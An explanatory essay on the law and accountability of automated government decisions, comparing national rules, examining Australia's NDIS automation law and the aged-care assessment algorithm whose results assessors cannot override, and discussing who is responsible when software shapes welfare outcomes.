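In 2023 the royal commission on Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, recommended that the government consider one law for automation across its services. The Attorney-General's Department held a consultation in late 2024. By 29 May 2026, according to Brennan and colleagues, the department had published neither a report nor recommendations, although parliament was already considering a major new law on automation in disability support.

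### Canada asks what is at stake

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is a government policy, not a statute, but it binds federal departments. A department must assess each system's likely effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and how easily those effects could be reversed. This assessment places the system at one of four impact levels. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones.

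This approach accounts for a danger that the Finnish and German tests can miss. The latest-month rule requires no judgment, but applying it to Pike could make her lose her home. However, the department assesses its own system, and requiring a human decision would not help Pike much if an officer approved her refusal in four seconds.

| Country | What the rule asks | Could software alone refuse Pike? |
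|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Does a more specific law say otherwise? | Yes, normally after she has had a chance to comment |
| Finland | Does the case need individual consideration, and did people define the rules? | Yes, if the income rule leaves nothing to weigh |
| Germany | Does a law permit it, and is there any discretion? | Yes, if a law permits it and there is none |
| Australia | Does the Act in question let a computer decide? | Yes, and the law would treat the refusal as an official's |
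| Canada | How serious could the effects be? | Only if the office rated the impact as fairly low |

### Why discretion is the usual line

*Discretion* is legal freedom to choose between outcomes by weighing the facts of the individual case. Brennan and colleagues use two invented laws to show when it is needed. The first gives a benefit to everyone listed as a citizen in a database, and a computer can check that list at least as well as a person can. The second gives the benefit to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, so someone has to judge how likely that is. Brennan and colleagues argue that simple software overlooks individual differences and that even sophisticated AI can rarely make a nuanced assessment.

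The claim about AI is too broad, because current language models could read Pike's payslips and point out the blank months. But a better model would not remove the legal objection. When parliament gives an official a choice, it normally expects somebody to make that choice in each case. Courts in Britain, Australia and other common-law countries therefore forbid officials to *fetter* their discretion, meaning that an official may follow a general policy but must stay willing to depart from it when a case calls for it. Software that applies the policy without exception does not meet that requirement.

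The New South Wales Ombudsman, whom Brennan and colleagues quote, applies this to automation. If an official can no longer exercise "genuine discretion", or in practice does not, the system conflicts with the statute and its outputs are unlawful. Because this test includes what officials do in practice, it covers advisory systems too. A caseworker who has the power to grant an exception but accepts every recommendation may be fettering that power as much as software would.

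### Where the line fails

An office can appear to remove discretion from a decision when it has only used it earlier. Suppose the statute says that a claimant must earn less than 1,100 a month but not how to measure this. One official chooses the latest month and another chooses the average of the last three. Both rules leave nothing to weigh, so either could pass the Finnish test, but they give opposite results for these two people:

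| | Last three months' pay | Latest-month rule | Three-month average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pike, whose employer paid her late | 0, 0, 1,800 | Refused | Granted (600) |
| A waiter who has just lost his job | 1,800, 1,800, 0 | Granted | Refused (1,200) |

A caseworker could use the average for Pike and the latest month for the waiter. Software can do the same if somebody writes an exception for late wages, but somebody has to decide how late the wages must be to qualify and what to do about people whose hours vary. Whoever makes these decisions exercises discretion once for everyone, before seeing any claims.

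Mäntylä and colleagues report that Finnish scholars also worry that choosing and framing rules can hide discretion. It is hard to tell whether a statute's wording gives officials discretion, and somebody has to judge which cases are routine enough to automate. The Finnish law does not remove the need for these choices, but it makes them easier to examine by requiring a record of the rules.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron argued that programmers can change a policy while translating it into software, without the public notice and comment that American agencies normally need before adopting a new rule. Colorado's benefits software, for example, contained hundreds of incorrect rules. On this view, Pike's problem began when somebody adopted the latest-month rule without telling anyone affected.

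Cary Coglianese and David Lehr were more optimistic about machine learning in *Regulating by Robot* (2017). American constitutional law limits how freely Congress can delegate its power and generally requires it to give the recipients a principle to follow. Coglianese and Lehr argued that learning algorithms could satisfy this requirement, because officials would still choose an algorithm's goal and someone would have to state that goal mathematically before the algorithm could run.

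A precise goal can still hide a contested choice. If the benefit office tells its software to make as few mistakes as possible, it treats refusing Pike as no worse than paying someone who is ineligible. The software should then grant any claim that is more than 50% likely to be valid. If the office decides that a wrong refusal is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%. The office cannot determine from data whether three is the right number. Stating the goal mathematically does have the advantage of forcing the office to choose a number, which it could publish for people to debate. If it publishes the number, Citron's demand for public rule-making is compatible with Coglianese and Lehr's defence of algorithms.

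### Australia automates "evaluative determinations"

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Parliament passed a bill to reform it on 19 August 2026, and the Governor-General signed it the next day (NDIS, 2026). The part on automation took effect a week later.

That part allows computers to make an *evaluative determination*, which means exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. According to Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the government's guide to the bill, a computer's action "is treated, for all purposes, as administrative action taken by the CEO", the scheme's chief executive. The process works like this:

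- The Act or a minister specifies a provision under which computers may act.
- The chief executive authorises the use of a program in writing and cannot delegate this power.
- For evaluative determinations, the chief executive also issues a public instrument listing circumstances and the outcome that must always follow from each.
- The circumstances must be objective enough for a program to detect.
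- A case that matches none of them goes to a person.

In an example from the Parliament of Australia memorandum, a computer could approve a cheap piece of equipment that costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and is consistent with the person's existing plan.

The government says that people will still decide really discretionary matters. This claim has some merit, because Australian statutes often use the language of judgement for simple checks. For example, the scheme may pay a claim only if the chief executive "is satisfied" that it arrived in time. Being satisfied is legally a state of mind, but in practice this check means comparing two dates. After *Pintarich*, a careful lawyer could reasonably want a statute before letting a computer do even this.

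But the definition is much wider than such checks. Brennan and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no earlier Australian law expressly permitted the automation of discretion. They object that the limits depend on an instrument that the chief executive writes and parliament cannot veto. The minister can also extend automation to any other provision of the Act, although parliament can veto the extension. If the provision involves evaluative determinations, the minister must first be satisfied that automating it is "appropriate".

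The instrument comes close to what the rule against fettering forbids, since it fixes in advance how the chief executive will always use a discretion. Parliament can permit this because the rule protects discretion that parliament itself gave to officials. Participants lose the chance that an official will see a reason to decide differently.

Sending unmatched cases to a person helps less than it seems to. A similar instrument at the benefit office might list a latest monthly income above the limit as a reason for refusal. Pike's claim would match that description, so no caseworker would see it. The safeguard catches cases the drafters knew they had not covered, but they would have wrongly believed they had covered hers.

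The chief executive may replace a computer's decision that is not "correct or preferable" and backdate the new decision to the day of the original. The chief executive cannot delegate this power either. The agency handles over 660,000 claims a day, so if computers decided them all and got one in 10,000 wrong, the chief executive would have 66 decisions to replace every day. Brennan and colleagues predict backlogs and want ordinary staff to have the power. Participants keep whatever rights of review they had before, but few people ask for a review when a small claim is rejected.

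The Act also requires the chief executive to take all reasonable steps to ensure that computers act only as the chief executive lawfully could. Failing to do so does not invalidate the computer's decisions, and neither does failing to tell someone that a computer made the decision. The Parliament of Australia memorandum justifies this on the ground that doubts about thousands of daily decisions would cause disruption. A court can still strike down a decision that is unlawful for another reason, but a participant cannot overturn a refusal solely because nobody tested the software properly.

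The bill changed a little in parliament. People with Disability Australia's *Supplementary Paper* (2026) proposed prohibiting automated decision-making. The government instead accepted more openness. The chief executive must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The department's summary of the Senate's August amendments, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), lists no further change to automation. Seven days is enough time to read an instrument but hardly enough to test it on unusual cases, and the Act does not require the chief executive to respond to comments.

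### New Zealand's broader and faster law

New Zealand's parliament passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill on 29 May 2026, the same day as its first reading. It became law on 4 June, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), and took effect on 1 July. Its main rule, quoted in 1News's *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026), allows the welfare ministry to approve an automated system to "make any decision, exercise any power, comply with any obligation" under specified provisions, "with appropriate safeguards". The ministry said this would not involve generative AI.

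That assurance describes the ministry's plans, whereas Finland's ban on machine learning is part of the law. In *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival*, a statement for the Green Party, Menéndez March (2026) says the law covers "any and all decisions on benefits". But the quoted rule applies only to specified provisions, so its reach depends on which provisions those are.

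The process also drew criticism. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law* reports that there were no committee hearings or public submissions, and that the government blacked out parts of its impact assessment. In Australia, by contrast, the rule about publishing instruments in advance came from concerns raised during a parliamentary inquiry.

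Louise Upston, the minister responsible, said the law would help deliver support efficiently and consistently and would not affect who is eligible, according to the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026). The statutory conditions may stay the same, but whether Pike or the waiter gets the money depends on how the software measures income, even though the limit is 1,100 for both of them under either income rule.

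### The case for binding decisions

People can get a decision much sooner when a system's output is binding. Mäntylä and colleagues report that Hungary's time limit is 60 days for a full procedure, eight days for a simplified one and 24 hours for an automatic decision. Someone who owes rent can lose their home during a two-month wait. At the scale of the NDIS, having officials check every claim is barely feasible. Spending one minute on each of 660,000 claims a day would take 11,000 hours, or nearly 1,500 people working on it full-time.

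Binding rules also protect people from officials. A wise caseworker would notice the blank months, but real officials can be more like the bail judges whose overrides were mostly no better than random. A caseworker who thinks that cleaners hide cash earnings can use discretion to refuse them, and nobody could tell from a single file.

A fixed rule leaves such a caseworker no discretion. The result doesn't depend on whether claimants are likeable or articulate, or on who opens their file. They can work out in advance whether they qualify, and the public can debate one rule instead of guessing how individual officials decide. The office can test the rule on last year's claims before using it, and any correction to the rule applies to everyone. The Finnish government made a similar argument for its 2023 law, saying that rule-based automation can promote equality because it treats similar cases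 alike.

This argument is strongest when the statute itself sets an exact test and the office has reliable data for applying it. If claims must arrive within 90 days, an official who checks the date by hand adds little except delay and an opportunity for favouritism.

### What a consistent rule can get wrong

Fixed rules treat people alike only in the respects that the rules measure. Pike and a clerk who earns 1,800 every month receive the same refusal, although their situations are very different. Davy, in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, accepts that a standardised tool is consistent but denies that consistency is fairness. Davy draws on *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Michael Lipsky's 1980 study of frontline public servants, who need judgement because rules are always incomplete and every client is different. Australian assessors who are rarely allowed to override an aged care tool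 similarly described themselves as "handcuffed".

Improving the rule is often the right response, as a supporter of binding decisions can argue, but somebody first has to notice that the rule is wrong, and automation removes many of the people who would. A caseworker who sees claims from three school cleaners in a week, all paid late, may ask the school what happened. If no caseworker sees those claims, the office has to wait for one of the cleaners to appeal.

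Errors can also grow very large before anyone stops them. Brennan and colleagues cite an audit of the computer system that calculates Australian pensions. From July 2021 to June 2024, estimated underpayments totalled A$1.33 billion and estimated overpayments totalled A$3.67 billion. Consistent processing therefore does not guarantee correct payment, although officials working by hand would not necessarily have done better, and at that volume they might well have done worse.

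A law could let software grant claims but leave any refusal to a caseworker. Brennan and colleagues would generally keep discretion away from computers but allow an exception where using them clearly benefits the person. In Pike's office, which grants 720 of its 900 daily claims, software could issue the awards overnight and send the other 180 claims to caseworkers. At ten minutes each, those would take 30 hours of staff time a day, compared with 150 for all 900. Pike's claim would be among them, and ten minutes is long enough for a caseworker to notice the two blank months. The software would also award money to some people who were not entitled to it, which could leave them in debt if the office could later demand it back. The law would therefore need to settle who pays for those mistakes.

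## What happens when assessors cannot override the result?

The Australian assessors who called themselves "handcuffed" use the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire connected to two algorithms. Since 1 November 2025, the algorithms have determined how much government funding an older person gets for help at home and how urgent the case is. An assessor speaks to every applicant, but neither the assessor nor the person who signs the decision may change the result.

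The programme, Support at Home, has eight funding levels. They range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. Someone placed one level too low loses between A$5,300 and A$20,000 of care a year.

### From the interview to the funding level

The assessor visits or telephones the applicant, asks about their health, mobility and circumstances, and enters the answers. The tool also contains 11 standard clinical tests, which the assessor uses as needed. Documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law explain what the first algorithm takes into account:

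- what the person is able to do
- how well the help they already have meets their needs
- "compounding factors" that make their care more complex than that of people with similar abilities and help

The Aged Care Rules, which have legal force, set out the first two parts of the calculation. They do not include the third part, which consists of regression equations, a statistical way of weighting several factors at once.

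The second algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue for funding. An "assessment delegate", who holds the legal power to decide, then approves the services and the funding level. But the delegate must follow the Rules, and the department says the Rules allow only the algorithm's ongoing level. According to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*, the assessor still helps to prepare the support plan and approve some services, within the limits of the result.

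### Human decision or automation?

Officials have some reason to call this human decision-making. The department says a delegate makes the decision, so the scheme does not depend on a deeming provision. The assessor's judgement also matters, because two assessors might disagree about whether the same woman can shower safely, and their answers could put her on different levels. Finnish law allows officials and software to divide the work in a similar way.

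Critics point out that once the assessor has entered the answers, neither the assessor nor the delegate can raise a level that looks too low. The Finnish arrangement assumes that the official has already considered everything that needs individual attention, but the IAT does not always allow for that. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports that the IAT repeatedly failed to identify motor neurone disease cases as urgent, although the disease can get worse very quickly.

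One question in the department's prepared questions and answers about the change begins, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The answer is that assessors play a critical role by using their clinical judgement to complete the tool. Both statements can be true, because assessors still exercise judgement about the facts but no longer about the funding level. The system is therefore binding on the level, even though no decision takes effect until a person has acted.

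### An override function with few permitted uses

Liao writes that early guidance said assessors would be able to override the tool's result, but the department withdrew that option before the tool went live. The software still has an override function. In a message prepared for 31 October 2025, the day before the launch, the department told assessors not to use it "to alter an individual's ongoing home support classification", for example from level 3 to level 4. They could use it only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. In its prepared answers, the department makes no exception for First Nations people, though it advises assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests.

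An assessor who overrides a result has to give a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the organisations that employ the assessors, as part of managing their contracts. It promised a "supportive and educational approach". But the contracts are worth A$1.5 billion over five years, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the Australian National Audit Office. The organisations therefore have a strong reason to discourage overrides.

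Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that the ban appears in a user guide, while the rule the guide cites, section 81-10, does not mention overriding. This objection doesn't help assessors much legally, because a rule that assigns everyone with certain characteristics to level 3 excludes level 4 even if it doesn't mention overrides. The objection is stronger as a complaint about scrutiny, because Scarr sits on the Senate committee that examined the Rules, and nobody had suggested to the committee that guidelines would stop assessors from overruling the tool.

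The ban may also hide disagreement. Assessors can still change what they enter, so one who believes that a woman needs level 4 could describe her as a little frailer than she is until the tool produces it. Assessors may be tempted to do this, though it is not a documented practice. It would be hard to detect because the altered answer would look like a fact about the woman, whereas an override records that the assessor disagreed, and often why.

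### What the trial assessments could support

The department answered doubts about the algorithm by pointing out that it was built on 22,002 assessments. Assessors carried these out in a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The department then hired a consultancy, Taylor Fry, to review the data.

In their review, which is among the department's released papers, Taylor Fry's consultants mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would "operate alongside funding assessments rather than determine funding directly" in 2024–25. They did not review the model itself, and they wrote that their scope excluded whether the system would perform well enough to "remove the role of a human decision-maker". They thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it affect anyone's funding, and they urged the department to validate the data further.

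The trial also collected little data on some needs, despite its total of 22,002 assessments. Assessors used each of two incontinence scales and a depression scale in fewer than 3% of assessments, or for at most about 660 people. The consultants thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for those tests. Assessors also seldom used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important these were.

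Data like these could be a reasonable basis for advice, but they don't show that the advice is good enough to bind an assessor. Showing that would require comparing the algorithm's levels with what people turn out to need. The Hindustan Times article describes the best method: assess many people, record the services they receive and check whether those services lead to good outcomes. It found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Experts instead used people's answers to estimate how much support those people would need.

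The same article warns that the error rates of the 11 tests compound when the algorithm combines them. They may not, because random errors in separate tests can partly cancel out. But errors in the same direction do not cancel, and the article also raises the possibility that the algorithm systematically gives people less than experts would.

The department also cites more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to revise the algorithm. But according to Liao, it emerged at a Senate hearing that the algorithm had never been trialled before the launch. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the assessment tool, told a journalist of her "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm.

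### What do the review requests show?

A person who disagrees with a funding level has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department to reconsider it. About 800 people had asked by April 2026, and Liao gives a later total of 989. Under the old system, there were 170 requests in all of 2024–25. If all 989 requests had arrived by early June, the monthly rate had risen about tenfold, from 14 to 141. Publicity or unfamiliarity with the new programme may explain some of the increase.

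By early June the department had finalised 606 of the requests:

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for in the published figures | 65 | 11% |

Among the 224 requests that ended with the decision either affirmed or changed, the department changed the decision in 59% of them. This percentage is a poor estimate of the algorithm's error rate.

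People who are happy with their level have no reason to ask for a review, so wrong decisions should be more common among the requests than among all decisions. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 pace, there would have been roughly 117,000 in the first seven months. Fewer than 1% of these would have led to a request, and the 132 changed decisions would be about 0.1% of the total. That 0.1% is not the error rate either, because many people with a wrong level may not have asked for a review. Some may have been too ill, and others may not have known why they received the level they did.

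The outcomes are also ambiguous. A reviewer may change a level because the assessor entered a wrong answer, even though the algorithm worked correctly. And if reviewers have to apply the same Rules as delegates, they must affirm a level that follows from correct answers, even if it is far too low for the person's needs. "Affirmed" would then mean only that the department had applied the Rules properly, not that the level was clinically right.

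Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has collected over 150 examples of people who received incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Such examples can show that a problem exists and help investigators find its cause, but they cannot show how common the problem is.

### The Ombudsman's report

On 26 October 2026, Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the assessment system. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and he confirmed that the law gives assessors no authority to replace its results. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that he thought the department had not understood important parts of its own legal scheme, and perhaps still did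 not.

According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, the ombudsman found that the department did not enforce the quality controls in its contracts with the assessment organisations, or check that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. This weakens the department's case, because if the assessor's judgement affects the result only through the answers, the quality of those answers depends on the assessor being qualified.

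Anderson also found that the department had misled people by giving the impression that earlier trials and consultations concerned the current model. They had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

He called the IAT a "technological black box" because there was no proper public explanation of how answers become results. In October 2025, an official had written in one of the department's released emails that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. These descriptions are compatible because the calculation follows fixed steps that an expert could check, but only if they can see them. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026. Anderson welcomed this but was not yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

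The Commonwealth Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). One called for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and publication of the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

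The most important of Anderson's ten recommendations is to change the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. He also called for a comprehensive review of the legislation and the rules behind the algorithm, an independent clinical evaluation, better explanations of how to seek review, and stronger audits.

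His investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. Orange City Life reports him as saying that many results were inappropriate, but his report does not have enough evidence to estimate how many. Its evidence is much stronger on the law, the lack of explanation and the weak controls. Because nobody can yet show that the algorithm is fairly accurate, those are good reasons to want an override even if it turns out to be.

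### The case for fixing the result

The department's main defence is that funding is limited and a standard method shares it out consistently, so that people with similar characteristics and needs receive the same support wherever they live and whoever assesses them. Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, said in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Minister Butler, doorstop* (2026) that the assessment system had reduced waiting times for assessments and improved accuracy. Shorter waits would be a substantial benefit, since about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025. The claim about accuracy is harder to accept without a published comparison between the levels the algorithm assigns and people's needs.

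Limited funding is a serious argument against letting assessors override the result. On 30 June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. If an assessor moves one person up the queue, others wait longer. The assessor has met the person who benefits but not the others, so a kind assessor could make the system less fair. Assessors might also favour people who are articulate or have persistent relatives.

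Money was not the only constraint. Rebekha Sharkie, a member of parliament from a small party, pointed out that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. Rae blamed care providers' lack of capacity, but figures Sharkie cited from Ageing Australia suggest that providers could have served another 30,000 people.

Consistency also helps only if the algorithm measures what matters. One family complained to the Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological illness, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. That wait might be reasonable for someone with the same abilities today but a stable condition. On 3 June 2026 the government created a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, which suggests the standard result was not adequate for them.

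Assessors might not use an override well, since most of the bail judges did not. But assessors have spoken to the applicant, so their position is closer to that of the child protection workers in Allegheny County, who did better. The department could find out how well assessors would use an override without changing the law. It could let them record the level they would have chosen, then ask independent clinicians to judge a sample of cases without seeing the assessor's level or the system's.

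### An override bill and a new review route

Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, introduced a bill to restore the override. The Greens and an independent senator, David Pocock, co-sponsored it, and the Senate passed it on 2 July 2026 although the government opposed it. Liao explains that the bill would let qualified assessors vary a result that is wrong in their clinical judgement. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and people assessed since 1 November 2025 could ask for a reassessment if they believed the algorithm's result was wrong.

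According to Aged Care Insite, the new power is for cases where the tool has *underestimated* someone's needs or priority. If assessors could only raise results, overrides would correct some underestimates but leave every overestimate in place, and total costs would rise. The extra spending may be worthwhile, since a support level that is too low can leave someone without help to wash or eat.

Both the Senate and the House of Representatives must pass a bill before it can become law. When the Ombudsman reported in October, assessors still could not override the result. A Senate committee then made 19 recommendations in an interim report on Support at Home, including an immediate change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) covered the recommendations on 26 November.

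The government has preferred to add reviews. The Weekly SOURCE (2026) confirmed in June that the government's "rapid review" of the priority system left out human oversight. According to Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026), Rae had promised a new form of human oversight for contested results by the day of the Senate vote. Under a procedure announced that month, assessors can refer results they think are wrong to the department. Anderson doubted this was enough. The department "noted" his recommendation for a general power to substitute decisions and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases.

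The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. If reviewers can only correct the assessor's answers, an applicant whose answers were accurate will get the same level again. To give that person a different level, reviewers need legal authority to depart from the algorithm's result. The definition of "exceptional" also matters, because an algorithm that slightly underestimates the needs of thousands of people produces very few cases that look exceptional.

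The government has also commissioned an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priorities, and plans to publish the report in the first half of 2027. The reviewers could answer the question the Ombudsman left open, but only if they compare the algorithm's results with independent clinical assessments of the same people, including people who never complained.

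## Who has to answer under each arrangement?

Accountability requires an actor to explain its conduct to a forum that can judge it and impose consequences. This is hard to achieve in Australian aged care, where a delegate signs each funding decision but cannot justify the formula behind it, and the officials who chose the formula do not sign the decisions. More generally, when software plays a large part in a decision, the person who signed it may be unable to explain it but may still be the easiest to punish.

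### Who could explain Pike's refusal?

Suppose Joan Pike appeals, and the tribunal asks why the benefit office refused to help with her rent. If a caseworker refused the claim on the software's advice, the caseworker can explain why the figure of 1,800 seemed more believable than her payslips. The tribunal could check this explanation against the case notes and a saved copy of the advice. But the caseworker can't explain why the software uses only the latest month. The tribunal will probably question the agency anyway, and leave a manager to question or discipline the caseworker.

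An officer who approved the draft refusal in four seconds can say little except that it looked fine. The manager who expected 900 approvals an hour could explain much more, but the log contains only the officer's name. Unless the office also keeps its targets and staffing plans, a forum that relies on the log will probably focus on the wrong person.

A supervisor has to answer for failing to step in, which is fair only if the office has defined what supervisors must notice. Overlooking Pike's result among 900 is hardly a breach of duty, but ignoring a screen that showed refusals had doubled probably is. Nobody can establish such a breach later unless the office recorded what the screen showed and who was on duty.

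If the software refuses the claim without an official acting on it, the agency can rerun the calculation, but the tribunal will also want to know why anyone thought the latest month was a fair measure. Only the people who chose the rule can justify it, and they may have left by the time Pike appeals. The office therefore needs to keep both the code and a record of the alternatives they considered, such as a three-month average.

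| | What they can explain | Records they need | Who can question them | What they risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Why they followed or rejected the advice | Case notes and the advice as it appeared | Their manager, sometimes a court | Discipline, in some countries prosecution |
| Supervisor | What they watched and why they did not step in | Alerts, screen contents and staffing | Their manager, an auditor | Discipline |
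| Agency head | Why the agency chose the software and how it checked it | Test results, approvals and error reports | The minister, parliament, an ombudsman | Dismissal |
| Minister | Why the policy accepts certain errors | Advice from officials | Parliament, the press, voters | Loss of office |
| Vendor | How the product turns inputs into outputs | Specifications and old versions | The agency, a court | Damages, loss of the contract |

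Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, divides blame between administrators and ministers by type of error. Administrative errors involve things such as data, calibration and monitoring. Political errors are failures to decide openly how to weigh values such as equity and efficiency against each other. If the payroll data reached Pike's office a week late, the head of the agency should answer for it. If the government had decided that refusing an eligible person was no worse than paying an ineligible one, the minister should defend that decision in parliament.

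Responsibility for the latest-month rule is harder to assign. The rule looks like a technical setting but determines who can pay their rent, so the minister and the agency head could each claim that it was the other's job. Santoro wants legislators and administrators to set limits on a system before the agency buys it, because the important choices have already been made by the time anyone reviews its outputs. Asking the minister to approve the latest-month rule before the launch would be a modest version of this.

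The vendor usually answers to the agency under their contract, and owes Pike herself an explanation only if it is a controller, as SCHUFA was. A proposed EU directive, since withdrawn, would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave organisations a reason to say a system had a human in the loop without being more specific.

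### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Dennis Thompson described what he called the *problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for them. In Pike's case, a policy officer might have proposed the latest-month rule, an analyst connected the payroll data, a contractor written the code, a tester passed it and the agency head launched it, but none of them meant to refuse a cleaner whose wages were late.

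Thompson assigned responsibility by asking what each official contributed and whether they had a good excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion. Ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who should have known. By this standard, a tester who noticed that the software refused claims with blank months, and kept quiet, is far more to blame than a contractor who correctly coded the specification. Thompson rejected holding whoever is at the top responsible for everything, because that ignores what the person could have known or prevented. He also rejected holding the whole organisation responsible, because that makes no distinction between those who behaved badly and those who did their best.

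Such an inquiry takes time, and it is quicker to blame whoever was closest to the harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish described how a person with little control over a system can protect it by absorbing the blame, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both focused more on the operators' mistakes than on how the technology had shaped those mistakes.

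In the benefit office, the officer in the approval queue is the most obvious *moral crumple zone*, because their name is on every refusal and they have four seconds to prevent each one. It can be fair, however, to blame a caseworker who had the payslips, the time and the power to decide, because that caseworker had real control. If no official acts on the claim, there is nobody at the end of the process to blame, so an inquiry might even focus on the people who chose the rule.

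Wilson and colleagues quote a related argument by the researcher Ben Green that policies requiring human oversight let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the resulting harm. Elish's cases make this plausible, but they are a few famous accidents and cannot show how often it happens.

### Whom does the public blame?

Experiments give some support to Elish's idea, though the most direct test concerns cars. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues described fatal accidents in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, but when both had, they blamed the machine less.

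For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor's liability. Each read one of four versions of a story in which a patient was harmed. The AI recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants judged doctors less liable for accepting advice to give standard treatment than for rejecting it. But rejecting advice to give unusual treatment did not reduce doctors' liability in the same way. If people judge caseworkers similarly, a caseworker would be most exposed to liability when making an exception for Pike against both the software's advice and the office's usual practice.

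*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) reports two preregistered survey experiments on three representative American samples. The experiments varied whether a judge agreed with the advice and whether it came from an algorithm or another source. Overall, respondents blamed the judge about as much for following the algorithm as for rejecting it, and using an algorithm made no significant difference to blame compared with other advice. Respondents blamed the judge more if they thought he or she had agreed with the algorithm to avoid responsibility.

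The two results may differ because medicine has a recognised standard of care, whereas people expect judges to use their own judgement. A benefit office falls somewhere between the two. What officials believe will happen to them also matters. The American judges who seemed to use risk scores to shield themselves from blame may have been wrong about how the public would react but right about how their superiors or the local newspaper would.

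When an AI replaces the official altogether, people still want someone to justify the result. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 participants. Participants blamed an AI about as much as a human who had done the same task, and they expected both to justify their decisions. But they assigned the human more responsibility of other kinds, including for what happens in future. Pike gains little from people blaming software, which cannot apologise or pay her rent.

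Delegating a decision to a machine may also benefit the person who delegates it. In a laboratory experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), people who delegated a task that could harm others escaped punishment more easily if they had delegated it to a machine than to another person. An agency head who replaces caseworkers with software might have a similar advantage, though a laboratory game is very different from a parliamentary inquiry.

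### Could nobody be responsible?

When many hands contribute to a decision, it is hard to identify the people responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody may be responsible. Normally a machine's maker or operator is responsible for what it does, because they can predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither could have predicted, so it would be unjust to blame them. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap.

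Pike's refusal does not fit this argument. The latest-month rule is fixed, and anyone who tried it on a claim with late wages could have seen the result. The argument is stronger if a learned model rejects her claim because of a combination of facts that nobody chose or understands, or if an AI agent processes her records in an unexpected way.

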